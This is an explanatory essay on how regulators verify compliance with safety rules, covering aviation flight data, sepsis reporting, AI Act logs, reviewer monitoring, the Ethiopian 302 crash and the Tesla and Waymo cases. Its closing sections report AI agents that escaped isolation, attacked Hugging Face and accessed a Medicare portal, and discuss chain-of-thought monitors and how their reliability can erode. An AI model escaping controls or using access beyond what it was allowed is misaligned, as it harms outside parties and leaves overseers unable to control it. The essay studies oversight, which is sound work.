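Airliners must carry a flight data recorder that can survive a crash. Many also have a quick access recorder, which is easier to download data from and sometimes stores more than 2,000 different measurements, normally once a second. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the FAA still lists as active guidance, describes how an airline can use these data in a voluntary program to monitor its ordinary flights.

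Maintenance staff collect the data every three to 20 days, unless the aircraft transmits them wirelessly. Software on the ground then searches for *events*, combinations of measurements that the airline has defined in advance. One of the FAA's examples is flying faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet for longer than a set number of seconds. The airline chooses that number, so two airlines that fly identically can report different numbers of events. If an airline changes its threshold, it can't easily compare event counts from before and after the change.

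An analyst has to check that each event was real, because a faulty sensor or a normal manoeuvre can produce a false one. For example, an aircraft may seem to have strayed from its approach path when the pilot was switching to a parallel runway.

Airlines can also take the same measurement on every flight, whether or not anyone broke a limit. For example, an airline could plot how long the 737 MAX anti-ice system stayed on in dry air each time. If crews typically switched it off after four and a half minutes, a count of breaches would not reveal a problem, but the plot would show that a small distraction could make many of them late.

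To count breaches of the five-minute limit, the airline needs to know the position of the switch, how long it stayed there, and whether there was visible moisture. The aircraft may well record the first two but not the third. Similarly, one event in the FAA's sample list is meant to match the warning that sounds when an aircraft isn't set up correctly for take-off, but that warning partly depends on the trim setting, which some aircraft don't record.

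The airline whose anti-ice results were "mixed" must have estimated moisture, perhaps from temperature and weather reports. The error in that estimate could be larger than the number of breaches.

### A rule that flags too many flights

Suppose crews switch on the anti-ice 10,000 times and leave it on too long in dry air on 200 of those occasions. The airline's software catches 90% of these breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other activations.

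| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No breach | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flags are real breaches. A manager who treated every flag as a breach would believe that crews miss the limit 6.7% of the time, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Compliant activations are so much more common than breaches that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

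The number of flags also understates improvement. If a reminder campaign halves the breaches to 100, the software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 495 other activations. Total flags fall by only 13%, from 670 to 585, and the manager may conclude that the campaign barely worked.

An airline that knows its software's error rates can correct the total. If *f* is the share of activations flagged, *s* the share of real breaches caught and *w* the share of other activations wrongly flagged, the true breach rate is (*f* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*). Here that is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or the correct 2%. But the result depends heavily on *w*. If the airline believed *w* was 4%, it would estimate a breach rate of 3.1%, and if it believed *w* was 6%, it would estimate 0.8%. To measure *w* to within one percentage point, the airline would have to test the software on about 1,800 activations that weather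 radar or other independent evidence had shown were not breaches.

If the airline checked only the flagged flights, it would learn how many flags were real but would not find any of the 20 missed breaches. A random sample of 500 unflagged activations would include about one of them.

For some flights, the airline doesn't have to guess whether the air was moist. Boeing's 737 manuals generally define icing conditions as visible moisture at a total air temperature of 10 degrees Celsius or below. In warmer air, a crew that leaves the system on for nine minutes has almost certainly missed the limit, whether or not there was moisture. An airline could count those cases exactly, but it would still know little about compliance in dry air at lower temperatures, where crews may behave differently.

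### Why the regulator sees so little

Inside the airline, a monitoring team that includes pilots reviews the events. Only the *gatekeeper*, typically a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can find out who was flying, and the airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement to contact a crew. Under the FAA's model plan, the data can no longer be linked to the crew after seven days. Talking to the crew can reveal causes that the recorder doesn't capture, such as a radio call that distracted both pilots. But the pilots' association AOPA notes that crews sometimes remember a flight in a way that is "shockingly different" from the recording.

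The FAA gets summary figures without names. Airlines with approved programmes brief local inspectors at least quarterly, normally at the airline's offices and without handing over data.

According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the rule behind this arrangement, airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the agency promised not to use the data against them. In 2000 Congress directed the agency to write that protection into a rule. The FAA first proposed to keep the option of using the data to compel corrections, but dropped it from the final version. It may now use data from an approved programme for enforcement only if somebody acted criminally or deliberately, so it cannot use the data against a pilot who forgets the anti-ice switch.

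FAA inspectors can still check the plan that an airline submits for approval. It should list the airline's events and their thresholds, which would show whether the airline monitors the anti-ice limit at all and what delay it treats as too long. The agency can also withdraw its approval if the airline doesn't correct a continuing pattern of violations, and data collected after the withdrawal are not protected. The public doesn't have similar access, because the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps what the agency receives confidential.

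This arrangement seems sensible for safety in general, since airlines would collect much less data without it, but it makes a particular directive hard to verify. The regulator that issued the directive has to take the airline's word for how often crews follow it, even when the airline has a nearly complete record.

### New York's sepsis clock

Hospitals in New York have had to report to the state how quickly they treat each patient with severe sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection whose early signs are easy to mistake for a minor illness. In 2012 a 12-year-old boy, Rory Staunton, died of it after an emergency department in New York sent him home. The following year the state required every hospital to adopt a protocol for recognising and treating severe sepsis quickly, and to report what its staff did.

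*Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* uses reports from 192 hospitals in 2015 and 2016. Within three hours, staff had to measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), take blood cultures, and then give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Within six hours, they had to consider three more steps, including a large dose of intravenous fluid for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate. Hospitals recorded how long staff took to complete each set of steps, called a bundle, after starting the protocol.

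Compliance improved while the state was tracking it, but remained far from complete. *Decoding Sepsis* cites results for 91,357 patients at 183 hospitals over 27 months. The share who received the whole three-hour bundle on time rose from 53.4% to 64.7%, so about a third still did not get all three of its fairly simple steps within three hours. The share for the six-hour bundle rose from 23.9% to 30.8%. Over the same period, the death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 28.8% to 24.4%.

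In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) used the state's reports to study whether the speed of treatment affected mortality. Of the 49,331 patients they studied at 149 hospitals, 82.5% had received the three-hour bundle on time. This figure is much higher than 64.7% because the study excluded patients who had not received the whole bundle within 12 hours.

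After adjusting for how ill patients were, Seymour and colleagues found that each extra hour taken to complete the bundle was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. For a patient with a 20% risk of death, a three-hour delay would correspond to a risk of about 22%. The result for antibiotics alone was similar. Patients who waited longer for the fluid dose to finish did not have a clearly higher risk, so that mandated step may be less urgent.

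Raw treatment times can be misleading because doctors often treat the sickest patients first. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reports that, among 1,559 patients at 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6% of those who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who waited two to three hours. Adjusting for severity of illness removes this bias only as far as the records capture how ill each patient was.

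Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019) compared states rather than comparing patients treated quickly with those treated slowly. Their study, *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis*, covered about a million admissions to 509 hospitals in New York, which mandated sepsis protocols, and in Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which did not. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals and for earlier trends, Kahn and colleagues estimated that by the tenth quarter under the regulations, New York's rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without them (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4).

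This is better evidence of an effect than most safety directives get, but two doubts remain. New York started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Hospitals under a mandate may also diagnose sepsis more readily. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients and 260 die. If its doctors also recognise 150 mild cases they used to miss, and 10 of those patients die, the rate falls from 26% to 23.5% even though the same people have died.

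A later federal measure, known as SEP-1, has required hospitals across the United States to report whether they complete a similar bundle since October 2015. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, followed 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals from 2013 to 2017. They partly avoided the second problem by identifying patients from clinical signs instead of the diagnosis on file. Lactate testing, which the measure counts, increased immediately after the measure began. Antibiotic use had already been rising and continued on the same trend. The trend in the share of patients who died or went to hospice care did not change either. New York's regulations may have worked better because they changed how hospitals treated sepsis as well as what they reported, or some of New York's improvement may have come from diagnosing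 milder cases.

### When the clock starts

The time stamps are the weakest part of the sepsis data. New York started the clock when staff began the protocol, which they could do only after someone suspected sepsis. A hospital that took five hours to recognise the illness and one hour to treat it would report one hour. In the terms used for operators, the measurement left out the time taken to notice the cue, which is often the longest part of the time required.

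A regulator that times only how quickly staff treat sepsis could miss a large part of the danger to patients. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* separates the delay before staff recognise sepsis from the delay before they treat it. Among intensive-care patients without septic shock, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high when recognition took more than six hours as when it took less than one, and 4.3 times as high when treatment took more than three hours as when it took half an hour or less.

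Another option is to measure time from triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient. Carreno, Nero and colleagues (2023) did this with New York data from 2016 to 2019 in *Three Year, Statewide, Assessment of Impact of Time to Sepsis Bundle Completion*. Triage has a definite time, but some patients develop sepsis only later, and counting from triage makes their treatment look slower than it was. The study included only patients whose bundle began within six hours of arrival, so it too excluded the longest delays in recognising sepsis.

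The federal rules count time from when the patient first met a list of criteria, and someone has to reconstruct that starting time from the notes. In an earlier study, from 2018, Rhee and other colleagues had three reviewers each examine the same 80 cases. All three agreed on the starting time in only 29. Depending on the reviewer, between 9 and 19 of the cases passed. Every event in those records had a time on it, but the reviewers still disagreed about how long treatment had taken because they disagreed about which event came first.

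### What the AI Act requires in a log

Regulators of AI will face the same question, since a reviewer's time limit could start when the system makes an error, when software raises an alert, or when the reviewer opens it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules.

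Article 12 is mostly about the system, not the person overseeing it. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The log doesn't have to show how long each of them looked at the match.

For other systems, a log could satisfy Article 12 and still leave out when the overseer opened an output and what they decided. The division between provider and deployer makes this worse. In the recruitment example, the provider's server may record when the program ranked an applicant, while the employer's personnel software records when a recruiter made the decision. Neither firm can calculate from its own log how long the recruiter took. If they combine the logs and the employer's clock is five minutes slow, some recruiters will appear to have decided before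 the program ranked the applicant.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that practitioners find such scattered logs hard to combine. Their report, published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It records what experts said and wrote, so it shows which problems practitioners notice but not how common those problems are.

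The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after putting them on the market. The lawyer Ian Gauci (2026) concludes from the NIST report that this duty is ahead of the available methods, writing in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that no validated methods or agreed metrics exist. NIST calls them "nascent", which is slightly more hopeful but of little practical help to a provider looking for a method to copy.

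### Four figures from a reviewer's log

Suppose Maria's employer goes beyond the legal minimum and logs when each alert appears, when she opens and closes it, and what she decides. The logs provide four obvious measures, all of which can look good while she is failing.

The share of all alerts decided within the deadline is a better measure than the average time from alert to decision, because the average leaves out alerts that never get a decision. The sepsis study that left out patients who never received the bundle had the same problem. Maria can read only 160 of her 400 alerts carefully. If she always takes the newest one, her average time to a decision is less than four minutes, even though she never decides the other 240. The share she decides within the deadline is at most 40%.

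The 240 unread alerts would show up in the backlog unless Maria selected them all at 4:55 and clicked "dismiss". Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. An auditor could easily catch the bulk dismissal by looking for 240 decisions in the same minute, but it would be harder to catch Maria if she dismissed one unread alert every few minutes.

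A firm can also measure the share of alerts that a reviewer opens, but some software opens the next alert automatically, which would put the share at or near 100% for anyone who keeps clicking. Recording how long each alert is on the screen helps somewhat, though the timer keeps running while Maria is on the telephone. Very short times are still informative, because she can't have read a two-page conversation that she closed in three seconds.

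The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects, is probably the least informative of the four measures on its own, though it is the most tempting to use. Two reviewers could each check 1,000 outputs and override 20, a rate of 2%, even if one caught all 20 of the system's errors and the other, checking a different system, caught 20 errors and missed 180. A rising rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have got worse or the reviewer may have become more careful. To distinguish between these explanations, the firm has to know which outputs were wrong.

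NIST's sources describe the lack of known right answers as a general barrier to monitoring deployed systems. These answers often arrive late, cost too much to obtain or never become available. For example, an employer won't find out whether an applicant that a hiring program ranked last would have been good at the job. Like the moisture outside the aircraft, that missing fact is needed to tell a breach from normal work.

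### Planting alerts with known answers

A firm can supply some of the missing answers by adding test cases to the reviewer's ordinary queue. Airport security has done this for decades. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and, once the screener has responded, reveals that the threat was a test. This tests screeners while they do real work with passengers waiting, which a laboratory experiment cannot do.

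Suppose Maria's employer plants 10 dangerous alerts in each of 30 shifts and she catches 240 of the 300. Her hit rate is 80%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. If she caught only 25 of the 50 planted on her five busiest shifts, her hit rate on those shifts would be 50%, give or take 14 points, which is still clearly below her overall rate. The firm can also use the harmless alerts she escalates by mistake to calculate her false-alarm rate, and then use both rates to calculate the signal-detection measures.

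The result also helps to interpret her other decisions. If she normally catches 80% of planted alerts and finds eight real dangerous alerts in the same month, there were probably about ten. This estimate is very rough and assumes that the planted alerts are as hard to spot as the real ones.

A firm could most easily fool itself about that assumption, because its engineers will plant the kinds of danger they already know about, and perhaps the more obvious examples of them. Maria may also learn to recognise the engineers' style. A regulator that relied on the results would want to choose some of the cases itself or have an outsider write them, just as it would not let a railway test only for safety glasses.

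Planted cases also change the performance they are meant to measure, because they make dangerous alerts more common. If one real alert in 1,000 is dangerous, Maria sees a real danger about twice a week, but 10 tests a shift show her 10 apparent dangers a day. As in a laboratory trial, she will probably do better than she would if dangers were rare. Testing all year would maintain that improvement, whereas results from a single month before an audit would probably overstate how well she does the rest of the year. The tests take half an hour of each shift if she reads them properly. The firm also needs a way to identify a test alert after she escalates it, before a colleague shuts down a working system.

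Reviewers have as much reason as pilots to dislike this monitoring. A manager can use a log of how long Maria looks at each alert to discipline her for a queue that nobody could have kept up with. If she expects that, she will protect her figures instead of reporting the overload. A developer could adopt the airlines' gatekeeper and let only one trusted colleague link results to names. But a regulator shouldn't copy the whole airline arrangement. It could leave individual reviewers alone and still require the firm to report hit rates and late alerts for each shift, because the firm decides how many reviewers to employ.

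No AI developer appears to have published such results for its own reviewers.

### Alerts that never appear

Reviewers can respond only to the alerts they receive, so if the monitoring software misses something dangerous, the log will contain no late decision or missed alert. A participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Tests that plant dangerous activity for the software to detect, instead of finished alerts for the reviewer, would at least show whether the software and the reviewer together can catch a known problem.

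Some monitoring software reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer or act. This can reveal an intention that the action alone would not. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers, acknowledges that this method misses some misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes ways to measure how much a monitor can detect. It finds that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone, that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable.

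A regulator can't assume that this will last, because a developer may unintentionally weaken the method. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of process supervision, which trains a model on its reasoning steps as well as its answers. This could make the model safer but its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing, and the brief accepts that it may still be the right choice. A developer that made this choice could see fewer alerts and shorter queues the following month, and its reviewers' figures would improve.

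## Investigations of accidents and incidents

Routine monitoring detects only the problems someone thought to look for. After a serious accident, investigators work backwards from the harm and may spend years on a few minutes of one crew's work. They can compare the flight data with the cockpit voice recording, examine the wreckage, interview trainers and put other crews through the same events in a simulator. They can sometimes find out whether the pilot noticed a warning, whereas a log might show the airline only that the warning appeared and the pilot did nothing.

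Four months before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, the FAA had ordered a procedure for the kind of fault the crew encountered. The crash therefore gave investigators a rare chance to examine a safety directive in use.

### The directive of November 2018

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and one was reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The MAX had a system called MCAS, which turned the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It did so if a sensor registered too steep an angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released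 the switch.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) gave airlines three days to put a procedure in the flight manual. If the stabiliser moved by itself, pilots had to set two switches to "cutout", which disconnects the stabiliser's electric motor, and leave them there for the rest of the flight. They could then move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. The FAA listed nine other indications that might accompany the fault, such as a shaking control column or an autopilot that would not engage.

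The directive does not name MCAS, set a time limit or require training. The FAA called it an interim action and allowed one work-hour per aircraft, at 85 dollars, as it would again in 2023. The total cost for the 45 aircraft then on the US register was 3,825 dollars.

Before cutting the power, a pilot can use the electric motor to *trim* the aircraft, which means turning the stabiliser until the aircraft flies level without anyone pulling on the column. The FAA wrote in the procedure that electric trim "can be used" in this way, but did not require it. This wording turned out to matter a great deal, because a pilot who cuts the power first is left with the stabiliser in the nose-down position and can move it only with the wheel.

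### Five minutes on Ethiopian 302

The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), which combines data from the two flight recorders with air traffic control records. They run from the left sensor's failure, just after take-off. A lower stabiliser figure means the stabiliser pushes the nose down harder.

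| Minutes and seconds | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Left sensor fails; the captain's column shakes to warn of a stall | 5.6 units |
| 0:39 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt | Starts to fall |
| 1:12 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS starts again; captain interrupts it and trims nose-up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
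| 1:54 | Crew most likely sets the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | MCAS sends another command, and the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | Cutout period ends | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | MCAS lowers the nose for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | Recording ends | |

The first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They used the switches 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. During that time, the control column was shaking, an automatic voice was warning them not to sink, and the captain was pulling on the column with around 90 pounds of force. He was also asking the first officer to talk to air traffic control.

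The switches worked, since the next MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still far out of position, and the pilots had to keep pulling with 80 to 110 pounds of force to hold the nose up. Their speed was already 332 knots and soon passed the aircraft's limit of 340. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* says the Ethiopian investigators' interim report concluded that the hand wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the stabiliser was 2.5 degrees or more out of position. After about two and a half minutes the crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS put the aircraft into a final dive that killed all 157 people on board.

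An auditor checking this flight against the directive would have to record that the crew used the switches and then breached the order to leave them alone. The breach makes sense only as a response to the pilots' situation after they had used the switches as the manual required, when they had to keep pulling hard on the column to hold the nose up. The hand-trimming step was probably not feasible at that speed. In the directive, the FAA cites Boeing's analysis of the fault but no trial of whether crews could carry out the procedure.

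### Where the investigators disagree

The Ethiopian bureau attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and called its activation "unrecoverable" (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed, writing that managing the event properly under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane" (quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*).

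France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, accepted that MCAS contributed to the accident but thought the Ethiopian report included too little about the 76 seconds before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. When the column shook, the crew should have disengaged the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on with the engines at take-off power. The aircraft therefore kept accelerating, which made the column and the wheel increasingly hard to move.

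The BEA's account also shows how much investigators can learn beyond what the logs contain. The flight recorder did not record the messages warning that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Investigators calculated that these messages had appeared and confirmed it in Boeing's simulator. Neither pilot mentions them on the voice recording, so the BEA concluded that the crew most probably never saw them. If so, the crew missed the cue for a checklist that called for disconnecting the autothrottle and setting a moderate power.

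The French and Ethiopian accounts conflict less than they seem to. The wheel may well have been impossible to turn by the time the crew needed it, as the Ethiopian investigators found, partly because the crew had missed steps three minutes earlier. The remaining disagreement is over how much to expect of two pilots who had just taken off when a false stall warning started and their other instruments then began to contradict each other.

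Investigators also disagreed about whether the pilots knew about the new instructions, which Ethiopian Airlines had distributed. The Ethiopian investigators held that they did. The BEA objected that the airline had relied only on Logipad, an electronic document system that could not show that crews had read and understood the instructions. The first officer's suggestion to use the cutout switches doesn't settle this. The older procedure for a runaway stabiliser already included the switches, so he might have suggested them without reading the bulletin.

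### The pilots Boeing assumed

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) examined why the original MCAS design had seemed acceptable. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the procedure from memory. On that basis it classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less strict safety requirements.

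Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavy. But Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor, so the column did not shake and no messages about speed or altitude appeared. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed had to deal with several problems at once, not just the one that Boeing tested.

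The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with the two accident flights and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew met the same fault and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew that landed safely began by countering several MCAS commands with the trim switch. The captain then used the cutout switches, moved them back, saw the problem return and used them again. This crew landed safely without responding as the safety assessment predicted, so a good outcome is poor evidence that the assumptions were sound.

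The NTSB's 2019 report is in some tension with its later criticism of the Ethiopian crew, but the two concern different things. The criticism is about whether the procedures would have worked if the crew had followed them, which is *e* in the formula *h*(1 − *pe*). The 2019 report is about *p*, how likely a crew is to follow the procedures when dealing with many alerts at once. An investigator can therefore defend a high *e* and still think Boeing was wrong about *p*.

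The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond promptly. It also wanted the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had found that these methods were missing.

In November 2020 the FAA (2020) replaced the emergency directive with one that required new flight control and display software, wiring changes, a sensor test and revised pilot procedures. An inspector can check most of these requirements by looking at the aircraft.

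### Why failures don't give a rate

Investigators learned the details of the successful Lion Air flight because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight and its recorder held data from both. If other crews had encountered the fault and dealt with it quickly, the only record might have been a short maintenance note.

Ethiopian 302 is the only flight known to have had this fault after the directive took effect. One failure in one attempt gives an observed compliance rate of zero, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 95%. Even this calculation assumes that investigators were as likely to hear about a success as a crash.

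The same problem remains with more accidents. Suppose that one missed action in 10,000 causes an accident and that investigators have two accidents to study. Operators have probably missed the action about 20,000 times. If the situation arose 100,000 times, they performed the action 80% of the time, and if it arose two million times, they performed it 99% of the time. To find out which figure is right, someone has to count the occasions that didn't end in an accident as well.

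To judge causes, investigators also need to compare accidents with ordinary shifts. For example, the operator might have been on the telephone in 15 of 20 accidents. If operators spend three-quarters of an ordinary shift on the telephone, the count is no evidence that calls cause accidents. If they spend a quarter of it that way, the odds of an accident are nine times as high during a call. Investigators can learn from accidents which question to ask, and the firm's logs are often the only place to look for the answer.

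### Did the Tesla recall work?

Regulators sometimes investigate the remedy itself. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one in front, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 after an investigation by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA quoted Tesla as conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update intended to keep drivers attentive.

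In the earlier investigation, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identified 59 crashes in which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. In 19 of those, it was visible for at least 10 seconds. An attentive driver can usually brake or steer well within five seconds, so in most of these crashes the driver probably had enough time to respond and didn't use it.

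Verifying that cars received the update is easy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by late January 2026. Few safety directives are adopted so completely. But this figure does not measure how long drivers of the updated cars look away from the road.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate and asked Tesla for information in May (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). The agency had three reasons to doubt the remedy, some much stronger than others.

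At least 20 crashes had involved cars with the recall update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update therefore did not prevent every crash, but these figures don't show whether it reduced the crash rate. The 20 crashes occurred over about four months, while the earlier investigation covered roughly 1,000 crashes over a different period and among a different number of cars. Comparing the crash rates would require the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update.

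NHTSA's test is better evidence. The agency covered the driver-facing camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The result doesn't show how well the update works when the camera has a clear view, but the agency found this weakness without waiting for a crash.

The remaining doubt was about settings that, NHTSA said, owners had to opt in to and drivers could readily reverse, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. If so, a car can count as remedied while its owner drives without the added protection. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many owners use the new settings and how long drivers look away on comparable roads before and after the update. Tesla's cars could presumably record much of this.

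No published conclusion to the inquiry is apparent as of November 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### When the robotaxis all asked for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the streets. According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. These requests surged because so many signals were out at once, and some cars waited for a response in streets that were already congested.

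A routine check would probably not have revealed this problem. On a normal day, a car occasionally meets a broken signal, someone answers its request, and the log records a quick response. The power cut caused a burst of simultaneous requests from across the whole fleet, which is hard for any queue to handle.

Waymo said that its cars had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but its account did not give the number of late responses, the longest wait or the number of remote workers on duty. The public therefore has a count of successes, whereas accident investigators usually have data only on failures. If 70 cars waited too long, the failure rate was about 1%, and if 700 did, it was about 9%.

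As a remedy, Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which would reduce the need for a person to act in time. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for the taxi service, said it was looking into the incident. It is unconfirmed whether the commission or the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reached any findings about response times. To check the remedy, a regulator could ask Waymo to simulate a citywide outage at rush hour with the normal night staff and report how long each request took to be answered.

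### Two incidents at OpenAI

In both OpenAI incidents, the slow step seems to have been noticing that something had happened. OpenAI did not trace July's three-day attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

METR, the evaluator that examined the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 10 seconds on each would need about 194 hours, so nobody could have read them all during the attack. But a person would only have needed to notice that agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating at all, which an automatic alert could in principle have flagged on the first day.

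No one has confirmed whether such an alert existed or whether one reached a person before 20 July. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape, but no court has tested this yet. If the software raised no alert, OpenAI needed better detection, and if alerts sat in a queue, it needed more reviewers or an automatic pause. METR's work on what the agents did and why can't show when staff first saw something wrong.

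OpenAI took longer to find the other incident. Its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

After 84 days, human response could no longer prevent the access. It could still limit the consequences, since the agency that runs a portal can check what an intruder saw and close the route, but the delay makes this harder, particularly if the agency keeps some of its logs for only a month or two.

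### Which deadlines applied

Several reporting rules might have covered these incidents, but none matches them exactly. Under California's SB 53, the most likely reason to report them would be that a model had deceived its developer to get around controls. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but this might not apply to the July attack, which happened during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not raise catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

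OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches seems the closest fit. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force. The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule, had that rule applied, depending on the date of discovery.

| Reporting period | Hugging Face, from 16 July | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Medicare, from 1 August | Medicare, from 31 August |
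|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 31 July | 4 August | 16 August | 15 September |
| EU Code, 5 days | 21 July | 25 July | 6 August | 5 September |
| New York, 72 hours (from 2027) | 19 July | 23 July | 4 August | 3 September |

In the Medicare incident, a notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI discovered the access on 26 August or later. It would have missed a five-day limit if the discovery was at any time in August. However, California's law requires reports to the state's emergency office and the EU Code requires them to the EU's AI Office, so telling the US government would not by itself have satisfied either. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI reported either incident under these rules. The rules also don't require notifying the affected organisation, which arguably needs the information first.

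### Dating a discovery

A regulator knows exactly when it received an incident report, but it relies on the developer for the date of discovery. An outsider could tell from Hugging Face's announcement that the attack was public by 16 July, but not when anyone at OpenAI first suspected the company's own agents.

Even an honest developer may struggle to say when it discovered an incident. Suppose an alert appears in Maria's queue on 1 March. She is behind with her work and opens it on 4 March, her manager confirms on 9 March that something serious happened, and the lawyers conclude on 20 March that it meets the legal definition. If a report is due 15 days after discovery, the deadline is 16, 19 or 24 March or 4 April, depending on which of these events counts as discovery. If the period starts when Maria opens the alert, every day of backlog gives her employer another day to report, so understaffed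 developers get later deadlines.

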